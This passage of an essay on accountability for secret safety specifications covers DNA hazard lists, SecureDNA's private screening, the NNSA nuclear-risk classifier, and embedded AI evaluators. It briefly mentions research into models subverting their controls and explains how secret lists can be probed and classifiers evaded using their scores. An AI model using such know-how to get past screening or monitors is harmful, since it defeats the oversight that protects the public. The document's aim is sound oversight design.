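Attested hardware can check secret data with much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor then signs a report with a key that the chip maker has certified. For the DNA list, the report would contain a hash of the checking program, the commitment C, the minimum list M and the result. Outsiders would read the published program, confirm that its hash matches the one in the report, and check the signature.

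The program runs at close to normal speed, so a check that takes Lean a few milliseconds would not take 16 minutes. The authority could also run checks that are far too large for today's zero-knowledge tools, such as simulating millions of orders against the secret list.

In return, outsiders have to trust that the chip maker designed the sealed area well and did not certify a false key at a government's request. They also have to trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip. The authority has the strongest motive to extract it and may have the chip in its own building. An independent laboratory could hold the machine instead, but then a flaw in the sealed area might expose the list to the laboratory's staff. With a zero-knowledge proof, the authority can use its own computer, and outsiders do not have to trust that computer.

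An authority could reduce its dependence on one chipmaker by running the check on chips from two companies in different countries and logging both reports. It could use zero-knowledge proofs for short, important rules, such as the limit on removals, and attested hardware for the large simulations. The authority should record in each log entry which method supports which claim, so that outsiders who later learn that a particular chip has been compromised can tell which results to doubt.

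Neither method can check a requirement that nobody has formalised. Suppose M contains the exact sequence of a dangerous virus, and the authority proves that its list does too. If the synthesiser looks only for exact matches, a customer could change one letter without affecting the virus and receive the order, even though the proof is correct. Preventing this would require a rule that covers every variant that still works, and biologists cannot yet define that set precisely enough for a machine to check.

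## Cleared reviewers and delayed opening

If biologists cannot express a safety requirement as a rule that a machine can apply, someone outside the authority eventually has to read the approvals. The law can allow a few cleared reviewers to read them now, under a duty of confidence, or make them public later.

### What a log gives a reviewer

Without a log, a reviewer must rely on the authority's officials, who decide which files to bring out and can edit a list before handing it over. With a log, the reviewer can choose entry 117, ask for the list and its salt, and check them against the commitment.

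The reviewer signs a finding and adds it to the log:

```
entry reviewed:   117, commitment C117
read:             the whole list, and the reasons for each removal
not seen:         the intelligence reports behind six sequences
verdict:          objection
full report:      commitment to 40 confidential pages
signed:           with the reviewer's own key
```

Naming the entry stops the authority from passing off a review of list 117 as a review of list 118. Reviewers of AI companies already work with documents that change. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published separate reviews of the February and March versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. The commitment to the full report stops anyone from quietly softening the 40 pages later.

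### How much a sample can catch

Suppose the authority has logged 200 hidden approvals, 10 of them are bad, and a reviewer has time to read 20. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that a random sample misses all ten is

```
C(190, 20) / C(200, 20)  =  180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191  ≈  0.34
```

The reviewer therefore has a 66% chance of drawing at least one bad approval. Reading 51 approvals would raise the chance to 95%. If only one of the 200 is bad, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it.

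These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad approval they read. A reviewer who recognises each one only half the time has a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample of 20 from a log with 26 bad approvals would still miss them all about one time in twenty. It makes sense to read every exemption and removal, and to sample only the routine entries.

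The authority must not be able to influence the draw. The reviewer could announce on Monday that the sample will depend on that day's signed root and Saturday's national lottery numbers. After the lottery, anyone can hash those values together with each entry number and take the 20 entries with the smallest results. Officials would then know which lists the reviewer was about to read, but this would not matter because the commitments already fix the contents. No sample can include an approval that never entered the log, so the method still relies on synthesisers to refuse unlogged lists.

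### What the Inspector General found

The US Justice Department's Inspector General has reviewed some of the secret approvals for FBI wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The FBI applies for these wiretaps to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side, and the target almost never sees the application.

In December 2019, the Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported on four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. His staff had interviewed more than 100 witnesses and examined over a million documents, and found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the judges who approved all four applications that another US agency had approved Page as a contact, and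 that he had given it information about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

One politically charged case could not show whether such errors were common, so Horowitz's staff looked at a wider sample. FBI rules require agents to keep a file, called a Woods File, with a document to support every factual statement in an application. A memorandum of March 2020 gives the results for 29 applications from eight field offices:

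| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications in the sample | 29 |
| Woods Files the FBI could not find | 4 |
| Files the reviewers could examine | 25 |
| Files with apparent errors or poorly supported facts | 25 |
| Average number of problems per application | About 20 |

In three of the four cases with no file, the FBI did not know whether one had ever existed. The FBI's and Justice Department's own checks should have alerted officials earlier. Those checks had covered 42 applications and found about 390 problems in 39 of them, even though field offices knew in advance which applications the checkers would examine.

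An error in a file does not necessarily make an approval bad. Horowitz's staff did not judge in 2020 whether the problems would have changed a decision. The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and eventually reported 209 errors to the court, four of which it considered material. The department was judging its own work, but the gap between 209 and four suggests that reviewers should state how serious each problem is in their findings.

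Horowitz's staff also chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, from more than 700 applications in a data set that the FBI supplied, so it cannot give a reliable error rate for the whole set. A public log would have provided an independent list of applications. If the FBI had also logged a commitment to each Woods File when it applied, it would have known later whether the file had existed. In a 2021 follow-up report, Horowitz found that files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications.

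### Reviewers inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside reviewers on comparable terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gave a METR team access similar to its own employees' in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

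Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

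Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where marked in the text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version of its risk report and answered more than two dozen questions.

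Cleared reviewers can use such access to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less basis for saying so.

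OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to six weeks and states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

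The terms restrict what assessors may repeat as well as what they may see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule for conversations with staff. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

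California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact some information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

| Arrangement | Who decides on redactions | Who has the full text | What the public learns about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
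| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR and Anthropic | Whether Anthropic used its power, and whether the findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI may request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo and OpenAI | How they affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request them | Transluce, OpenAI and the board's safety committee | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
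| SB 53 documents | The developer | The developer, which must keep it for five years | Their character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits |

A log would strengthen all four. SB 53 gives no outsider a routine right to read the full text and does not require the developer to deposit a copy or a hash. An investigator who demands the text after four years has to trust that the developer has not edited it. If the developer had logged a separate salted commitment for each paragraph, it could open the permitted paragraphs and keep the others hidden, but it could not change any paragraph later. Transluce could do the same with the report it gives to the board committee.

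### When the reviewed body controls the reviewer

An organization that decides who may read its confidential material can choose sympathetic reviewers. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member on security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest grounds, and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing but does not overturn it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over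 time.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence against capture, but Anthropic could still revoke the access METR needs to disagree again.

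Money can create a similar problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug a training run, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

A statutory reviewer is harder to remove, but can still be denied records or dismissed. From 2010, the FBI argued that it could withhold certain records, such as grand jury and wiretap material, from the Inspector General unless the department's leaders approved. Congress had to pass a law in 2016 to settle the dispute. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night, though not Horowitz.

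Some reviewers learn of a problem but are not allowed to describe it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was using the law to collect telephone records in bulk.

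Bank supervision, which Anthropic has compared with its arrangement for METR, has the same weakness. Examiners' findings are confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, and no one had told its depositors about them.

An approval log could give reviewers a small right to speak that the authority cannot take away. The law could let a reviewer log any of four verdicts without permission: "no objection", "objection", "unable to decide" and "access refused". Four choices convey at most two bits of information about each approval. But evaders might still infer from an objection to a new list that the list has a gap. To prevent this, the reviewer could log a commitment to the verdict at once and open it after the authority has had 30 days to repair the list.

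When a reviewer publishes only a one-word verdict, the public also has to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that relying on such trust is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly verify. In her view, standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. DNA screening is more developed, since specialists can at least test a list against known hazards. But if two reviewers reached different verdicts on the same list, outsiders could not tell who was right until they could read the list.

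### Opening dates and split keys

The authority logs an opening date beside each commitment, and that date should depend on why the content is secret. A list of chosen variants might open a year after the authority replaces it, and an exemption might open when the laboratory publishes its research. Any extension should require its own entry, with a reason, a new date and the signature of someone outside the authority, such as a judge.

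Governments already use such dates. Under a 2009 US executive order, most historically valuable classified records are automatically declassified after 25 years. Agencies can claim exemptions, which can last 75 years or longer for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Automatic declassification only removes a legal barrier, so somebody still has to find the file and release it.

To make opening less dependent on the authority's goodwill, the authority can encrypt the list and its salt, place the encrypted file in several archives, and split the decryption key among custodians. Pedersen's method for sharing a salt works for a key too. Suppose that over 20 years each custodian has a 20% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others:

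| Shares needed to open the file | Chance that nobody can open it | Chance of an early leak |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five | 67% | Less than one in a million |

Requiring three of five custodians is a reasonable compromise, but the custodians must be independent. If all five work for the same government, one minister may be able to pressure them all. A court, a parliamentary library, a university, an audit office and a professional body would be harder to control, though a state may refuse to clear some of them.

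A thief with 20 years to work could still collect three shares one at a time. The custodians can prevent this by changing their shares without changing the key. In a small example in which any two of three shares recover the key, let the key be 4 and calculate modulo 11. The line 4 + 3x gives the custodians 7, 10 and 2. They add a random line that passes through zero, say 5x, which contributes 5, 10 and 4:

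```
old shares    7   10   2      from 4 + 3x
added         5   10   4      from 5x
new shares    1    9   6      from 4 + 8x
```

Any two new shares still give 4. But a thief who stole custodian 1's old share, 7, and custodian 2's new share, 9, would draw a line through them and get 5, which is wrong. In practice, each custodian contributes part of the random line, so no one knows all of it. The custodians then destroy their old shares. If they repeat this every year, the thief has to steal enough shares within a single year.

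### Opening without anyone's permission

Custodians can also refuse to act when the date arrives. A time-lock puzzle, which takes a predictable amount of computing to solve, can replace them. The solver has to square a number repeatedly, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so using many computers at once does not help. The person who set the puzzle knows a secret shortcut and can encrypt the file in seconds.

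Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published a time-lock puzzle in 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A second team with specialised hardware needed only about two months. Such puzzles are therefore an unreliable way to set an opening date, and they stay locked unless someone chooses to solve them.

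A more accurate method uses drand, a public service run jointly by several organisations. Every few seconds, a large enough group of them produces a digital signature on the next number in a sequence. Anyone can encrypt a file so that the signature for a chosen future moment decrypts it. Once the authority has published the encrypted file, it cannot prevent the file from being opened at that time, though the file will stay encrypted if the service shuts down first.

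No one can postpone the automatic opening if the content turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The encrypted file also lacks the lasting secrecy of a Pedersen commitment, because a quantum computer could break drand's elliptic-curve cryptography and open every stored file early. Automatic opening suits old exemptions and expired trade secrets, where an early or badly timed release would do limited harm.

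### Content that stays closed and entries past their date

Some content, such as a method for making a virus more contagious, may never become safe to publish. American law treats nuclear weapons designs similarly, setting no date for their automatic declassification.

An entry of this kind should have a date for its next review instead of an opening date. Every five years, say, a reviewer who has not read the list before would check it against the commitment, consider whether any part had become harmless, and log a new finding. Different reviewers may notice different mistakes, and a later reviewer will know of hazards discovered since the authority signed. The public would still have to rely on other people's judgement while the list stayed closed.

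The rules also need to cover an authority that lets an opening date pass, as Houston's courts did with their seals. Anyone can use a computer to scan the log for overdue entries. The authority should then have 30 days to open the entry, log a properly signed extension, or admit that it has lost or destroyed the file. If it does none of these, the custodians should release the key to a cleared reviewer, not automatically to the public, because a list of pathogens can still be dangerous after the deadline. Until the authority complies, reviewers should count the entry as bad whenever it turns up in a sample.

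Missing the deadline should also have consequences for the authority. Each synthesiser could compare a new list with the one it holds, accepting additions but refusing removals and exemptions until the authority had dealt with the overdue entry. Companies waiting for an exemption would then have a reason to press for the opening. Shutting down every synthesiser would punish laboratories for an official's delay, and rejecting new lists entirely would leave new hazards unblocked.

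## Classified and hazard-revealing AI safety specifications

Some specifications may never be safe to open to the public. Suppose an intelligence service gives the DNA authority six sequences that it has linked to a foreign weapons programme. Biologists with security clearance could review them, but the government that supplied the sequences also decides who gets clearance. Or suppose the authority adds a virus that hardly anyone yet knows to be dangerous. Anyone who read that entry would learn something harmful, and a well-informed biologist might guess it from published research. Working systems already handle both problems. An American nuclear weapons agency has turned classified knowledge into rules for an AI company, and the screening service SecureDNA checks orders against a list that it keeps secret from its customers.

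### Nuclear indicators from a weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier, a program that labels conversations, which the company and NNSA developed to detect Claude users who may want help with a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then listed risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read and kept the knowledge behind it secret.

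| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Classified knowledge about weapons | NNSA |
| Risk indicators | NNSA and Anthropic |
| Users' conversations | Anthropic |
| Invented test prompts and the classifier's labels | NNSA and Anthropic |
| Summary of the test results | Everyone |

Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported an accuracy of 96%. The classifier got 96.2% of all its labels right, catching 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones.

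Those three figures reveal how Anthropic composed the test. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so the share of weapons prompts was

```
(100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8)  ≈  73%
```

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty. Over a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics, such a classifier would raise 36,000 false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews related flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

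The test provides less evidence about whether the indicators were good enough, because NNSA supplied the indicators and the example prompts and then judged the answers. If NNSA had overlooked a route to a weapon, the test would probably have omitted it too, and the classifier would have scored just as well. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any third party checking NNSA's work.

A log would help if the classifier later failed. NNSA could log a commitment to each version of the indicators, and Anthropic could log one to each version of the classifier and the test prompts. Neither organisation could then rewrite its part to shift the blame, and an investigator with clearance could find out whether the indicators had omitted the topic or the classifier had missed something they covered.

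NNSA's use of a lower classification level would also suit the six sequences on the DNA list. The intelligence service could keep its sources at the highest level and release the sequences at a lower one, so that more biologists could read them. Biologists don't need to know where the intelligence came from to judge that a toxin is dangerous. But only someone with access to the intelligence could notice if the service had found a seventh sequence and left it off the list.

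The government would still choose the reviewers. It could clear only biologists from its own laboratories, or take two years to process a critic's application. Parliament could make this harder by nominating the reviewers itself, setting a deadline for each clearance decision, and letting a judge hear appeals in private. The log could record how many nominees the government had refused. If the government cleared two out of twelve, the public would have reason to doubt the reviewers' independence without learning anything about the list.

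An AI company that receives secret rules is a poor substitute for such reviewers because it depends on the same government in other ways. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a dispute in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by disabling the models for all its customers. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was about to lift the controls. The dispute was not about the nuclear classifier, but a company that needs a government's permission to sell its products may hesitate to complain that the government's secret indicators are too weak or flag too many innocent people.

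### How SecureDNA hides the list and the orders from each other

In the DNA example so far, every synthesiser has stored its own copy of the list, so a thief who broke into one machine could read all of it. SecureDNA keeps the list off the machines, which have to query a server about each order. Customers regard their orders as trade secrets, so the orders must stay hidden from the server too. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how SecureDNA keeps both the list and the orders secret.

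The synthesiser's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, called windows, and checks each one for an exact match with a window from a known hazard or a predicted variant. Ordinary hashes would not protect such short pieces from guessing, so SecureDNA uses a hash that depends on a secret key. A separate computer, the keyserver, applies the key without seeing what it is applied to. Small numbers show how, with every result reduced to its remainder on division by 23:

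1. The synthesiser converts a window into a number, say 3. It picks a random exponent, 5, and sends the keyserver 3^5, which leaves 13.
2. The keyserver raises 13 to the power of its secret key, 4, and returns 18.
3. The synthesiser removes its own exponent by raising 18 to the power 9, because 5 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the size of the group. The result is 12, the same as 3^4.
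4. It sends 12 to the database server, which looks for 12 among the hashed hazards and answers yes or no.

The keyserver receives only 13, which any window could have produced with a suitable random exponent. The synthesiser never learns the key. The database server holds a table of results like 12, and with numbers of realistic size it cannot recover the order or the hazards from them.

Anyone who held the whole key could test guesses against both, so SecureDNA splits it among several keyservers, as custodians can split a decryption key. In the earlier example, custodians 1 and 3 held the shares 7 and 2. Two keyservers with those shares would adjust them by public factors and return 4 and 16, which multiply to 64 and again leave a remainder of 18. The keyservers regularly renew their shares and also replace the key itself, for example every two weeks.

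With each answer, the database server can send a signed and dated receipt recording how many windows it checked and which version of the table it used. Together with an approval log, the receipt could let a laboratory show that its order was screened against a list the authority had logged. However, each new key changes every entry in the table, so an outsider could not tell a routine key change from a new list. The keyservers would have to prove, in zero knowledge, that they had raised every old entry to the same secret power and done nothing else.

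Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. It denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This is good evidence that the list blocks little harmless work. To look for omissions, they confirmed that the system detected sequences from every species on the control lists of the United States, Europe and the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. Those lists are public, so the test could not show whether the system would catch a hazard missing from them.

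All of SecureDNA's entries were publicly known hazards at the time. Baum and colleagues suggest that a researcher might later add an emerging hazard whose identity only that researcher and one approved curator would know, but only after outside experts had tested the whole system by attacking it. A specification can hardly have fewer than two readers, and this arrangement would leave a single curator to judge whether the entry was right.

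Sherman and colleagues, who reviewed the system independently, concluded that it protects customers' orders well but found a flaw in how machines log in. The servers could not be sure which synthesiser was talking to them, although the synthesiser could verify the servers. If an honest synthesiser connected to a corrupted keyserver, the keyserver could pose as that synthesiser and use its query allowance to probe the hazard list. The researchers built a working demonstration of the attack but rated the risk as low, since the attacker must first corrupt a server and the monitoring staff would probably notice. Version 1.1.0 adopts their fix, which changes about five lines. Cryptographers had already published a rigorous proof for the underlying mathematics, but it did not cover the login.

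### Learning a secret list by asking about it

A salt stops people from testing guesses against the commitment in a log, but they can still test guesses on a machine that enforces the specification. A synthesiser has to reject forbidden sequences, so each rejection or acceptance reveals something about the list of forbidden sequences.

Guessing the secret entries by testing every possible sequence would take too long. A window of 30 letters has 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences, and Baum and colleagues' first prototype, which could screen 10^10 letters a year, would need more than 100 million years to check them all. But a guesser can start from the scientific literature. If ten secret entries come from 1,000 plausible candidates, 1,000 questions are enough to identify them. Even if the machine gives only one yes or no for a whole order, the theoretical minimum is about 78 answers,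 because there are roughly 2^78 ways to choose ten candidates from 1,000. A cap on questions would have to be much higher than that to leave room for the busiest honest laboratory.

SecureDNA sets caps, which its servers apply over 24 hours. Sherman and colleagues found that each synthesiser could choose its own cap and create as many identities as it liked, though the servers now also impose a limit. The SecureDNA team told them that it relies mainly on monitoring, in which unpublished software flags unusual patterns and staff can cut off the culprit. Periodically changing the variants also makes old answers less useful. Sherman and colleagues accept that this gives significant protection, but warn that monitoring is expensive to sustain for many years and that nobody can guarantee it will continue. Monitoring also adds another secret component that outsiders must take on trust. The authority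 could log a commitment to each version of the monitoring software and let cleared reviewers test whether it detects unusual patterns.

Law can make it riskier to guess which hazards are listed. According to NTI, the US policy of November 2026 requires screening services to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. A guesser who finds a listed hazard therefore leaves a record. But an evader wants an order to be accepted, and accepted orders raise no flag.

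Baum and colleagues mention a way to close part of this gap. Suppliers would store hashed records of past orders, and trusted parties would keep the old keys and release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check old orders against hazards discovered since, and might catch someone years after their order passed. An authority could go further and rerun the previous year's orders whenever it added a hazard, then publish how many the new list would have refused. This would give the public a rare measure of what the old list had missed, although most of the refused orders would have come from legitimate laboratories. It would also keep old keys in regular use, which weakens the promise of privacy to customers.

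The screening system can also give customers less information. SecureDNA shows customers which part of an order matched a public hazard. When an order matches a secret entry, it should report only that it has refused the order. A customer who believes the refusal is a mistake would then lack the details needed to contest it, so a cleared reviewer would have to hear the complaint.

### One list, from drafting to opening

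Most of a hazard list does not need to be secret, so the authority can begin by splitting it into a public part and a hidden part. The public part of list 42 would name the official control lists it covers, which reveals nothing new, and describe how the machine looks for matches. The hidden part would consist of separate files for the classified sequences, the newly discovered hazards and the variants that the authority has chosen to screen for. Each file needs its own salted commitment because each will be opened under a different rule. The authority signs all the parts together so that no official can later combine the public part of list 42 with a hidden file from list 41.

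The rule for combining the public and hidden parts of the specification matters as much as how they are divided. The machine should refuse an order if any part forbids it. Hidden entries can then add prohibitions but never cancel them, and exemptions have to be logged as separate approvals. An outsider who reads the public part knows the minimum set of orders the machine will refuse, whatever the hidden parts contain.

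Lists used in practice complicate this guarantee. SecureDNA removes windows that also occur in harmless genes, because they would cause false alarms, and has not published the software that generates its database. A public list of removed windows would show people trying to evade screening what the machine does not check. The authority could put the removals in a fourth hidden file and prove in zero knowledge that no public hazard has lost more than, say, a tenth of its windows.

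The log entry might look like this:

```
approval       list 42, replaces list 41
applies to     all synthesiser models
public part    hash of a file that anyone can download
hidden part    commitments to four files:
                 classified sequences    next review in five years
                 new hazards             next review in five years
                 removed windows         next review in five years
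                 variants in use         opens one year after replacement
combining      refuse if any part forbids
proofs         limit on removed windows
               no hazard dropped since list 41
signed         two named officials
```

Each step in the list's life then supports one or more of the five checks:

| Step | Check it supports |
|---|---|
| The authority publishes the public part | Adequacy, for known hazards |
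| It logs salted commitments to the hidden files | Integrity |
| Synthesisers reject any list that is not in the log | Completeness |
| Machines compare their list with the log, or keep the server's signed receipts | Correspondence |
| Anyone verifies the proofs and the two signatures | Compliance |
| Cleared reviewers read the hidden files and log their findings | Adequacy, as far as the public trusts the reviewers |
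| Independent testers order hazards of their own choosing | Adequacy, for what they try |
| The authority opens a file, or new reviewers read it again | Adequacy, in hindsight |

Before a test, the authority must log its list without knowing what the testers will order, or it could add those sequences. The testers should log a commitment to their chosen hazards before they start, so that they cannot later drop the ones that make the authority look good or bad. Afterwards they publish only the total, such as 188 refusals out of 200, and give the details to the authority in private.

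American policy already provides for such tests. According to NTI, NIST will attack screening services and suppliers to see what gets through. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes that by 2030, 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. Its tests can expose a company that screens badly, but they are less likely to expose a hazard that NIST overlooked. NNSA's tests had the same weakness. Testers from another agency or country would bring hazards from their own files. A foreign government that buys synthesisers could do this without access to the secret list.

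A specification for an AI system's behaviour is harder to split into public and hidden parts. The public part of the nuclear classifier's specification could be one sentence saying that the classifier must flag requests for help with making a nuclear weapon. The hidden indicators would still determine almost entirely which conversations it flags. The rule that hidden entries may only add prohibitions is also less reassuring here, because an extra indicator could mark students or campaigners as suspects. Users may not notice that a background program has flagged them, whereas a laboratory notices when a synthesiser refuses its order. Reviewers would have to look for overly broad indicators as carefully as for missing ones, and the company could publish how many flagged conversations proved harmless.

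### Can anyone answer for content that outsiders cannot read?

A sceptic could grant that all of this works and still object to calling it accountability:

1. An authority is accountable for an approval only if someone independent can judge whether its content is adequate.
2. If the content is hidden, nobody independent can judge that.
3. So a log of hidden approvals provides no accountability.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to defend the log has to find fault with one of them.

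The first premise is too broad, because an authority can be held accountable for more than the content of its list. A committee could dismiss a director for swapping lists after an outbreak, keeping an exemption out of the log or ignoring a reviewer's objection, without any member reading a sequence. The sceptic can rightly reply that people want the authority to prevent epidemics, and that a blank list with perfect records would prevent none. The premise therefore holds for accountability over whether the list works, and a defender of the log should claim only that it supports the other kinds of accountability.

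The first premise also sets no date for the judgement. Officials who expect experts to read their list in ten years have a reason to take care over it now. By then the harm may have occurred and the officials may have retired. This objection is strong but not complete, because an inquiry after an accident could read the file in private at any time, and the commitment would prevent the authority from improving it first. The prospect of later opening the file adds some pressure when it contains classified sequences. If the file describes a virus that may never be safe to describe publicly, the public will not see it, and the pressure comes only from future inquiries and reviewers.

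Delegation challenges the second premise, because selected reviewers can read content that is hidden from the public. The sceptic replies that a government that controls clearance can make sure the reviewers are not independent, and that even if they are independent, the public has to trust them instead of the authority. The law can reduce the first problem by taking the choice of reviewers away from the government, but it probably cannot eliminate it while the government holds the secrets.

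The second reply is somewhat weaker if the public can measure how good the reviewers are. An audit office could occasionally give them a doctored list from which other specialists had removed ten known hazards. It would log a commitment to the doctored list beforehand and publish the number of gaps the reviewers found. Their silence about the real list would be useful evidence that it is complete if they had found nine of the ten gaps, but not if they had found two. Reviewers must not be able to recognise a doctored list, and the audit office must ensure that no machine ever accepts one. The exercise tests only whether reviewers notice missing hazards that are already known, so it provides little evidence about their skill with new ones.

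Splitting the specification into public and hidden parts leaves less to dispute, because anyone can judge the public part. Sceptics will suspect that the authority moves whatever might embarrass it into the hidden part. A published limit on the hidden part's size would help, and reviewers could confirm that each hidden entry has a good reason to be hidden. SecureDNA launched with only public hazards on its list, so an authority that wanted to hide half of its entries would need to justify doing so.

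Black-box tests, in which testers see only what the machine does, do not depend on the second premise, because they judge the list by its results and nobody has to read it. However, testers can try only what they think of, and an attacker may think of something they missed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that AI tools can reformulate known hazards as sequences that differ greatly from the originals, while screening has often relied on similarity to them. This is also a problem for the sceptic's argument, because a biologist who read the entire list could fail to see that such a sequence would slip past it, and would do better to test the machine. Hopkins recommends that policymakers build on NIST's benchmarks, which compare screening tools by what they can do.

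Testers learn more from a classifier's scores than from a yes or no. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave testers from the US and UK governments' AI institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close each attempt had come and refine the next. Long collaboration also uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single test would. The same scores would help people evade a classifier, so an authority could restrict them to cleared testers. The public cannot run even the simplest test on a classifier like the nuclear one if it labels conversations without notifying anyone.

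These replies still leave the sceptic with a narrower conclusion, that a log of hidden approvals provides no accountability for adequacy unless someone independent also reads or tests the content. A secret AI safety specification can have meaningful outside scrutiny, but only a few outsiders can do the most important part. Everyone else can verify that those few examined the list in force, that the authority did not change it afterwards, and that it responded to their objections. For classified specifications, the whole arrangement depends on whether the law gives somebody other than the government a say over clearance. For specifications that reveal hazards, the state may have no wish to shield itself, and the difficulty is finding enough experts who understand the danger and can keep it secret.

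### The case for logging nothing

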